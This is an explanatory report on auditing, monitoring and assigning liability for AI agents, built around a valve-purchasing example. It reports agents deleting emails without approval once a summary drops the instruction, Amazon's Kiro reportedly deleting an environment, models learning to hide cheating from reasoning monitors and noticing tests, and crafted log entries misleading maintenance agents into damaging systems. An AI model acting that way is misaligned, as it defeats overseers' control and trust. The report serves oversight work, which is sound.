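Restoring a state can fail when the harness cancels a run and removes its text from the history, because the server may still hold the model's stored computation for that text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this leftover computation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. They expect this mainly on servers that keep one session open across the cancellation. Rebuilding the stored computation fixed every case.

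#### Instructions lost in summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues placed instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens long, and had various programs shorten the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived.

The share of instructions kept varied widely around the average. Two methods that do not use a language model to write the summary kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the prompt. In one set of conversations of only 10,000 tokens, about 90% of the instructions survived. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, partly because of the cost, so a newer agent may do better. Real instructions were lost as well as artificial ones. When Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints already present in real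 software tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

The same study also tested what an agent does when a summary omits an instruction. The agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 in which the summary kept it.

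A complete conversation history can mislead an auditor if the agent was working from a summary of it. Suppose a buyer tells a purchase-order agent to wait for samples, a summary drops the instruction, and the agent orders the valves. The history still contains the instruction, so the agent appears to have ignored it. The auditor also needs the summary, because that is what the model received.

Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss by having a small model copy instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which the harness adds after each summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. An auditor could also compare the list with each summary. But the list works only if the agent obeys it. In the email test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction after the summary. The €12 limit in the valve company's harness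 does not depend on the agent's obedience, and no summary can remove it.

#### The test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of them normal and half with planted faults. There were 20 faults of each of six types, including false source labels, dropped instructions, reused approvals and incomplete restorations. They compared how many faults could be detected from each kind of record:

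| Record | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The OpenTelemetry spans caused false alarms because they lacked lasting records of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. The fixed checks on transfer records missed only instructions whose meaning was lost when a summary reworded them. Detecting most of these required a language model.

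The result shows that the additional fields contain information ordinary traces lack. It is weaker evidence about live agents, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that match the transfers their method records. Other faults, such as a supplier's plausible but false invoice, could give a much lower figure. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live systems.

#### The cost of storage

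Transfer records are small, averaging 524 bytes, because they contain fingerprints and pointers instead of full texts. If the purchase-order agent handles 100 emails a day and each run has 20 transfers, the records take up about one megabyte a day, or less than 0.4 gigabytes a year. Checks that don't need a model also add little delay.

Much larger operations need more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day with a thousand transfers each would produce half a terabyte daily, excluding the texts themselves. Every input repeats the whole history, so saving each one in full would store the same email many times. Saving each text once and pointing to it avoids this. Agents that operate a screen need the most storage, because a thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, and the harness can't retake them later. Cropping the images saves space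 but may remove something that turns out to matter.

### How auditable current agents are

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence of an auditability problem in six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

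Nian and colleagues treat these findings as indirect evidence, reasoning that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the connection is loose, because a project could fix all 617 problems and still keep no log, or keep an excellent log of an insecure tool. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category, so some of the others may be false alarms. Several of the projects are research software, and the scan included no commercial products.

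Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three kept only an append-only log that the harness itself writes, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. The result covers only what the frameworks provide, since a company can add a second record of its own.

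### When the log is missing

Some evidence can survive the loss of a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method for groups of agents that slightly changes how likely each agent's model is to choose particular words. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text that an auditor with the right key can use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly. That was better than the alternatives, which reached at most 4.2%, but still too low to be a basis for assigning responsibility.

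The company would also have to install this method before the loss, and the pattern cannot show whether an order followed the rules. Other systems' records are usually more useful. Dai and colleagues found that, in one set of runs, the model provider's stored copies of the calls exactly matched the researchers' outside record, so a provider that keeps such copies could supply part of a missing trace. At the valve company, the ordering system would still have order 7731, the authorisation server would have any grant, and the mailbox would probably have both suppliers' offers. The auditor could use these records to settle the dispute about the buyer's approval, but not to establish whether the agent ever read the cheaper offer.

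## Monitoring running agents and finding the cause of a failure

An audit trail may settle a dispute about one valve order months later, but by then a faulty purchase-order agent could have placed a thousand more. To stop the agent sooner, the company has to notice the fault while the agent is running. In a 2025 Cleanlab survey of 95 teams with live agents, fewer than one in three were satisfied with their tools for observing and restricting agents, and about 62% planned to improve observability within a year.

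### What to watch

Alerts for the purchase-order agent could look like this:

| Signal | Example of an alert | Possible cause | First response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | One supplier lookup in ten fails | Database fault | Pause new runs |
| Delay | A run has lasted 40 minutes | A loop, or an approval nobody has seen | Look at the run, then end it or find a buyer |
| Cost | A run uses 20 times the usual number of tokens | The agent keeps repeating a search | End the run |
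| Refused actions | Checks block 15 orders in an hour instead of one | A faulty rule, or a hidden instruction | Hold all orders and read the blocked ones |
| Unusual access | The agent opens suppliers' bank details | A hidden instruction, or a stolen credential | Withdraw the agent's credentials |
| Sampled quality | Three of 50 sampled orders have the wrong part | A bad change to the model or its instructions | Go back to the previous version |

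Each alert compares a figure with its normal level, which shifts whenever the company changes the agent. In Cleanlab's survey, 70% of regulated companies rebuilt their agent software at least every three months. A new model that writes longer answers could set off the cost alert when nothing is wrong, so it makes sense to compare runs of the same version.

All six alerts are triggered by something the agent does, so they miss what it fails to do. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions and off-the-shelf models detected at most 49% of violations. The valve company could set a timer that alerts a buyer if an offer is within half an hour of expiring and the agent has neither ordered nor declined.

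An alert can also depend on several steps, for example when an order above €4,000 has no earlier approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that applied general rules of this kind to recorded runs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs had no timestamps and rarely included approvals. Poor records therefore weaken live monitoring as well as later audits.

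### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Suppose the agent has opened suppliers' bank details, which no order requires. The company could respond like this:

1. The harness starts no new runs and holds every tool call that has not yet gone out.
2. The authorisation server withdraws the agent's credentials.
3. The IT team saves the traces, the agent's memory and its working files before anything overwrites them.
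4. The team reverses the changes it can reverse and lists the ones it can't.
5. Someone finds the cause, and the agent restarts once the company has dealt with it.

The pause works only if the harness still responds to commands, so the company also needs to revoke the agent's credentials. Revocation may not take effect immediately. If the ordering system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a token that expires at 11:15 keeps working until then.

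Undoing the work is harder, because an agent's actions leave effects in several places. Shah and Kathrotia point out that deleting a failed step from the model's input doesn't restore a changed file or recall a sent message. They cite tests in which saved copies of the whole working environment restored files and programs that rewinding the conversation had left altered. But restoring the company's own systems reverses nothing at the supplier. The company can delete a draft order or cancel one that is still waiting to go out. Once the supplier has accepted the order, cancelling it requires the supplier's consent and perhaps a fee. If the agent has emailed the €12 ceiling to the supplier, the company can't undo the disclosure.

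Restoring the ordering system to its state at ten o'clock would also erase everything the buyers have entered since then. Reversing the agent's changes one by one avoids this but requires a complete list of them.

Restoring the data and running the task again may not prevent the same failure. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, blind retries repeated the same underlying errors. If the agent had ordered the wrong valve because of an outdated supplier record, it would probably do so again on a second run.

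### Runs that look healthy and are wrong

With the outdated record, every figure on the dashboard looks normal. The lookup succeeds, the run takes 28 seconds, no check blocks an action, and the closing summary reports an order for 400 valves. Agents handle this kind of fault badly. Shah and Kathrotia cite the ToolMaze benchmark, in which agents recovered least often when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code.

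Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such silent failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The final state of the database determined whether a run had succeeded, whatever the agent had told the customer. The researchers then tested how well different signals separated 596 failed runs from 64 successful ones. The percentages show how often a signal ranked a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 50%:

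| Signal | Failure ranked as more suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| Length of the transcript | 64% |
| Number of steps | 72% |
| Another language model's judgement | 43% |
| Difference between the run's text and that of successful runs | 55% |
| Difference between the model's internal activity and that in successful runs | 79% |

The judging model labelled 99% of runs as failures, and its stated probabilities did no better than chance. A successful run could end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one, so the model could infer little from the conversation. Run length was also an unreliable signal, since failed runs were longer than successful ones at the airline but slightly shorter at the shop.

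Internal activity was the best signal, but a company can read it only if it runs the model itself or the provider gives access to it. The signal was also much weaker among runs without tool errors, where it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 62% of the time. The text comparison depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's side of the conversation. In a comparison with a different set of runs, it scored 81% when GPT-4o played the customer and 55% when a local open model did. A monitor that has learned what normal supplier emails look like may therefore get worse when suppliers start using AI to write them.

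As with automatic checks, most of a monitor's alarms are false when failures are rare. Suppose two of the purchase-order agent's 100 daily runs fail, and a monitor flags 60% of failures and 10% of good runs. It flags about 11 runs a day, of which 1.2 on average are failures, too few to justify stopping the agent at every flag. But a buyer who reads the flagged runs finds more than five times as many failures as one who reads 11 runs at random, which contain only 0.22 failures on average. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using such monitors to rank runs for review.

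Another way to find silent failures is to check the result itself. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that had to update a savings report and replied that it was done. The saved report listed $1,147 of spending at Amazon, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the report with the account data.

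The checker Sauron receives a list of criteria for the task. One model searches the trace and the final data in small pieces and proposes claims, each with its source. A separate verifier fetches the source and tests the claim, using ordinary code for exact values and an isolated model call for anything that needs interpretation. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. In a test on 637 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a planted fault, it detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

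On 100 ordinary runs with human-labelled results, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. The checks cost about $298, or $3 a run, for tasks with a median of 20 tool calls. Each task also needed its own list of criteria, with 26 on average. The purchase-order agent does much the same task every time, so the company could write one list and reuse it to check a daily sample of runs.

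### Finding the step that caused the failure

A failed run does not usually show where it went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another overlooked a film in it at step 16. The group answered five instead of six at step 19 because of the mistake at step 16, which is the step to fix.

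Failure attribution is the task of finding that step from the trace. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a definition that later work has largely kept. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The decisive error is at step

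t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The cause of a failure can be defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into success. If an agent misreads a valve's diameter at step 2 and orders the wrong valve at step 3, correcting either step would save the order, but the cause is step 2 because it came first.

#### The starting point in 2025

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. GPT-4o was best at naming the responsible agent when given the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the step when shown the log one step at a time, and was right in 14.2% of cases,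 compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every error in a trace, not only the decisive one, and name its type. The benchmark has 148 traces with 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 11% of the errors. Length was again a problem. The software repair traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process enough text to attempt them.

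#### Results in 2026

Newer methods do considerably better. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used information from which earlier ones. Their system then marks suspicious steps, traces what led to them and what they affected, and asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors through such a map, but starts from a user's complaint where there is one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program instead of a large model. The program is trained on labelled failures and ranks the steps of a run by their wording in about nine milliseconds.

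| Study | Failures tested | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 in Who&When | 52.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, five models | 126 short runs in Who&When | 40–52% |
| Jiang and colleagues, five models | 58 long runs in Who&When | 22–31% |
| Duan and colleagues | 126 from Who&When | 37.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures in TraceElephant | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 planted errors in Who&When Pro | 80.3% |
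| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted errors in Who&When Pro | 90.9% |

The best result on Who&When has risen from 14.2% to 52.7%, and better models explain only part of this. When Deng and colleagues gave the same new model the whole log at once, it found 17.9% of the steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for a method that removes irrelevant steps before the analysis. Jiang and colleagues and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) both report no clear advantage for generally stronger models.

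The much higher scores in the last two rows were measured on artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of the planted steps when they hid the content words, so it probably relies partly on the form of these errors. On agent software it had not seen in training, it found 49.0% of the steps, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always naming the last step would have found.

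Naagarajan and Streif found that this crude rule was right in 67% to 96% of cases in their own tests. Most of their failed agents had simply stopped too early, and by convention the point where the agent gave up is labelled as the wrong step. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures. If the purchase-order agent looks up the supplier and then needlessly hands the offer to a buyer, no step made the order impossible, so it makes little sense to look for a single wrong step.

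The rule does not explain the progress on Who&When, because the last step was the right answer in only 0.8% of the 126 failures that Duan and colleagues used. The progress looks real, but nearly half the answers are still wrong, and long runs are the hardest. Those are also the runs people would most like help with, since a person can read a short one, such as the four-step valve order, in a minute.

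Attribution is already useful for narrowing a search. On those 126 failures, the program's first three suggestions included the correct step 77.8% of the time. The runs averaged only about nine steps, so random suggestions would have included it 34.6% of the time. Totals over many failures can also be informative when single answers are not. In the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues examined, all three of their weak methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use such totals to decide which part to repair first, but it should not use them to blame anyone for a particular order.

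Improving the records may help more in finding the cause of a failure than improving the tracing method. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, tracing backwards found the exact faulty step in 10.8% of runs using ordinary OpenTelemetry spans and in 98.3% using their fuller transfer records. Without the fields that link each text to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. Like their detection rates, these figures would probably be lower for natural failures.

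### Why the agent's explanation is not evidence

An agent's account of why it took an action is written after the fact, even though asking for one seems to be the quickest way to investigate. The model retains nothing from the call in which it chose the action. The harness sends it the conversation and the question, and it writes a plausible explanation of that text, as it could for a trace that another model had produced. The answer will usually be fluent, as the PocketOS agent's was after it deleted the database.

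Text an agent writes before acting is better evidence than text it writes afterwards, because the earlier text may have influenced the choice, but it can also be incomplete or misleading. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide signs of cheating when a monitor read their reasoning during training.

An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. For example, if the agent attributes its order of the wrong valve to an ambiguous email, the company can replay the run on a copy of the ordering system, 20 times with the original email and 20 times with a clear one. If the agent orders the wrong valve 18 times with the original and 17 times with the clear version, the ambiguity was not the main cause. A single replay of each would prove little, because the agent can act differently on the same request.

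Replays are reliable only if an agent behaves in a test as it does at work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reason to doubt that the newest models do, because they often generate text suggesting that they may be in a test.

### What watching each agent alone misses

If two purchasing agents each order 200 valves to meet the same request for 200, each run looks correct on its own. Only a monitor that adds up their orders will find that the factory is getting 200 valves too many. Monitoring also has to track information across agents, because one agent may read a confidential price and pass it, with nothing to show that it is confidential, to a second agent that has permission to email suppliers.

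Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests with planted failures in which errors spread more in longer chains of agents. Suppose one purchasing agent has to compare three offers but invents two of them, and a second agent places an order based on that comparison. The second agent has done its job correctly, so a monitor that watches only that agent detects nothing wrong.

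When the valve company catches one agent inventing offers, it should therefore check every other agent that has read that agent's work. Blocking the false comparison is probably not enough, since the other agents may already have it in their histories. Restarting them without that material seems safer, although the company would lose whatever else they had learned during the task.

To find those agents, the monitor needs a record of what each agent read. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the source of every message and tool result that passes between agents. They also cite a defence called INFA-Guard, which uses the spread of an attack to distinguish the agent that started it from those it corrupted. The company might replace the agent that started the attack, but it only needs to clean up the others.

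### When the monitoring software is the target

A monitor must receive a lot of confidential material to be able to reconstruct a run. For the purchase-order agent, this includes suppliers' emails, the price ceiling and the results of every lookup. Many companies also send all their model calls through a gateway, a program that forwards the calls to different providers, tracks their cost and keeps a log. The gateway also holds the providers' keys. An attacker who controls it can read the work of every agent that uses it, and may be able to change the agents' instructions.

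On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of the widely used open-source gateway LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index for Python packages. The added code searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and the settings where programs commonly keep their model keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The code was discovered because a mistake made it keep launching copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory.

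PyPI blocked the package within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the two versions, replaced their own credentials and paused new releases. They traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had compromised earlier. Users of the official container image were not affected, because it installed specified versions of its components instead of the newest ones. Everyone who had installed an altered version had to delete it and replace every secret on the affected computer.

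The valve company could reduce this risk by keeping its gateway on a fixed version, running it on a separate computer with no other credentials, and letting it contact only the model providers and the log store. Restricting its contacts would have stopped the LiteLLM code from sending the data it collected directly to the attackers' server. This restriction would not help against an attacker who can log in to the log store, so the harness should remove passwords and keys from the traces before sending them.

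Attackers can also reach a monitor through the material it reads. Shah and Kathrotia describe attacks on agents that maintain computer systems, in which crafted requests left misleading entries in the logs. The agents took these entries as signs of a fault and damaged the systems they maintained while trying to repair it. A filter that cleaned the log entries using their known structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal work. A company that has a language model read its purchasing logs should be as suspicious of suppliers' text in those logs as of suppliers' text in the mailbox.

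## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the purchase-order agent orders 4,000 valves instead of 400. The model added a zero when it copied the quantity from the supplier's email. A check normally compares each order with the factory's request, but the agent's vendor had accidentally disabled this check in an update. A buyer then approved the order without noticing the quantity. The supplier has delivered the valves and wants €47,200, which is €42,480 more than the company meant to spend.

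Six parties contributed to this order or have to live with it:

| Party | In the valve example | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How often the model miscopies or disobeys |
| Agent builder | The vendor that supplied the harness | The checks, the approval screen and the logs |
| Tool provider | The maker of the ordering system | Which orders the system accepts |
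| Deployer | The valve company | The agent's task, permissions and limits |
| Supervising employee | The buyer | Approval of single orders |
| Affected outsider | The supplier | Very little, though it could have queried an order ten times the size of its offer |

One organisation may fill several of these roles, for example when a company builds its own agent. Ojewale and colleagues point out that dividing the work among organisations can hide who is responsible, because failures often arise where one organisation's part meets another's. In this case, the vendor may have relied on the ordering system to reject unusual quantities, while the maker of the ordering system may have relied on the harness to do so.

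### Cause, authority and liability

A party causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without something that party did. By this test, the model's extra zero, the vendor's update and the buyer's approval all caused the wrong order, since removing any one of them would have prevented it.

Authority is the right to decide. The buyer had authority to refuse this order, and the head of purchasing had authority over what the agent was allowed to order.

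Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The valve company will probably have to pay its supplier even if no manager saw the order, though many legal systems make an exception when the other party must have realised the order was a mistake. The model helped cause the loss, but it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies an old legal distinction to customer-service chatbots. A bot's actual authority comes from its scripts and protocols, while its apparent authority depends on what the company has led customers to believe. A supplier cannot see the company's internal limits, and after filling dozens of the agent's orders it has no reason to suspect that one for €4,500 needed a buyer's approval. The company may therefore have to honour an order that broke its own rule, unless it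 had told suppliers about the limit. The rule still determines who inside the company has to explain the order.

### Owners, inventories and written limits

A company can decide who will answer for an agent before anything goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording which team started a project, who owns the system in production, who authorised it, and any waivers of the normal rules. An entry for the purchase-order agent in the company's inventory of agents could look like this:

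| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of purchasing, by name |
| Purpose | Create purchase orders from suppliers' emails |
| Version | Agent 2.4, with its vendor and model |
| May do alone | Order from approved suppliers, within the factory's request, up to €4,000 |
| Needs a buyer | Any order above €4,000 |
| May never do | Change bank details or accept new contract terms |
| Who can stop it | The owner, any buyer, the IT engineer on call |
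| Waivers | Each with a reason, an approver and an end date |
| Next review | 1 March, or earlier if the model or the owner changes |

The owner needs the power to change the agent's limits, add reviewers and switch the agent off. Without these powers, an owner can explain failures but not prevent them. A single owner would also have settled part of the dispute over the missing approval for the 400 valves, because the owner would have had to make sure somebody sought it, whoever was at fault for the omission.

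*Reimagine 2026*, a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, draws on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), the report recommends starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom only after it has proved reliable, like a new employee on probation. An agent with a new model is arguably a new employee too, so the valve company could lower the €4,000 limit for a few weeks after each change of model.

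An inventory contains only the agents that somebody has reported. Some organisations in the AWS interviews still used reviews designed for six-month projects, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. The Brazilian bank Bradesco asks a few questions about each project, such as whether it uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved, and the combination of answers determines its controls. Quick approval for harmless projects would give teams less reason to hide them. The valve company could also compare its inventory with its list of software accounts and its bills from model providers, but it would still miss an agent that an employee runs under a personal login and pays for privately.

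### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon built the coding agent Kiro, sells it to customers and has its own engineers use it. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked Kiro to an AWS outage in December 2025. The table compares the newspaper's account, as summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, with replies from Amazon:

| Point | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
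| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiro's part | Engineers let it make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Cause | Errors involving Amazon's own AI tools | User error: an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | Mainly China | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
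| Other cases | At least one more in recent months | The claim of a second event at AWS is "entirely false" |

Amazon and the newspaper agree that the outage happened and that Kiro was involved, and the newspaper's account is compatible with Amazon's explanation that the engineer had too much access. They disagree about how long the outage lasted, its main cause and whether there was a second case. Amazon's published statement does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

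Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. So either somebody approved the deletion or the default was not in force. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". This suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion, but neither account settles whether anyone did.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. As with the PocketOS deletion, this is a fair point about prevention, but an engineer working by hand would not necessarily have chosen to delete a whole environment. The phrase "user error" also does not specify who configured the role. If the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, someone else may have made the decisive mistake.

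Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in this wording. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and any who worked with the tool may have had their own reasons to blame it.

A second dispute began in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's retail site. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

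The approval rules are also partly in dispute:

| Rule | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Peer review for access to live systems at AWS | Amazon confirmed it in February |
| A senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Reported; Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |
| Two reviews for each change to 335 critical retail systems, during a 90-day "code safety reset" | Reported; Amazon's March statement does not mention it |

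The second row comes from The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, and the third from NDTV, which cites Business Insider. The two-review rule would not contradict Amazon's denial if it applied to every change, with or without AI. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the one confirmed rule, or whether the review covers access by agents.

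### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Amazon's dispute was mostly about blame within one company. When an outsider loses money, a court may have to decide who pays. The best-known ruling comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

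Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had given it negligently, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that this had cost him money. The tribunal accepted all five points (Sookman, 2024). It rejected Air Canada's argument, which in the tribunal's view treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), and 812.02 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

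The decision is weaker support for a general rule about agents than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot did not use AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Sookman thinks the airline might have explained how it had trained and tested the system to argue that the answer was wrong but not negligent. A company with good records could try that defence in a later case.

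German courts reached similar results in 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that on 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from falsely claiming that the clinic's two managing directors were medical specialists. The ruling was not yet final in June. The court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and the Canadian case as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages. In June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

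All three cases concern what software told people, rather than an action such as placing an order. A 1972 case is closer to the valve order: a US appeals court held that an insurer was bound by its computer's renewal of a policy, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. That reasoning fits an agent less well because nobody wrote the agent's steps in advance, although the company chose to let it place orders.

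Newer disputes are still in progress. Amazon has sued Perplexity over purchases made by Comet, the AI company's browser agent, according to *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* by the consultant Goryachev (2026). PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for agents that harm consumers as still wide open.

### Which duties bind and which are guidance

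The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the valve agent probably falls outside these rules. If the company used a similar agent to rank job applicants, three articles would matter most:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
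- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it.
- Article 26 requires deployers to give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

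Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. An auditor who asks in spring about an order from the previous summer could find that the company had lawfully deleted the log. Besanson stresses that turning a duty such as the one in Article 14 into a runtime check does not certify legal compliance, because a rule in code may not match a regulator's reading of the law.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an action that cannot be undone, and regular checks that this oversight still works. Following the framework is voluntary, but the ordinary law of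 contract and negligence still applies.

US brokerage firms must follow the existing rules of the industry's regulator, FINRA, on supervision and record-keeping, whatever technology they use. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human validation or beyond their intended authority. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, where to involve people and how to track what agents do, but these suggestions create no new obligations.

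In the United States, the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

### Deployer, developer or shared liability

Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound by the contracts its human agents sign, and it is liable for the errors of writers it hires. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with software even when the software was less careful.

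The SAFE AI Act draft puts more of the burden on developers, who can correct a model's fault for all their customers at once. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to follow control, and so to reach the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and held the evidence. The three positions give different results depending on why the agent ordered 4,000 valves:

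| Main fault | Deployer liable | Developer liable | Shared by control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company never set a limit on quantity | The company pays for its own omission | The developer pays for a gap it could not see | The company pays |
| The vendor's update switched off the check | The company pays for the vendor's mistake | The model developer or the vendor pays, depending on who counts as the developer | The vendor pays most |
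| The model's error passes every working check | The company pays for a fault it could not repair | The model developer pays | The split is unclear |

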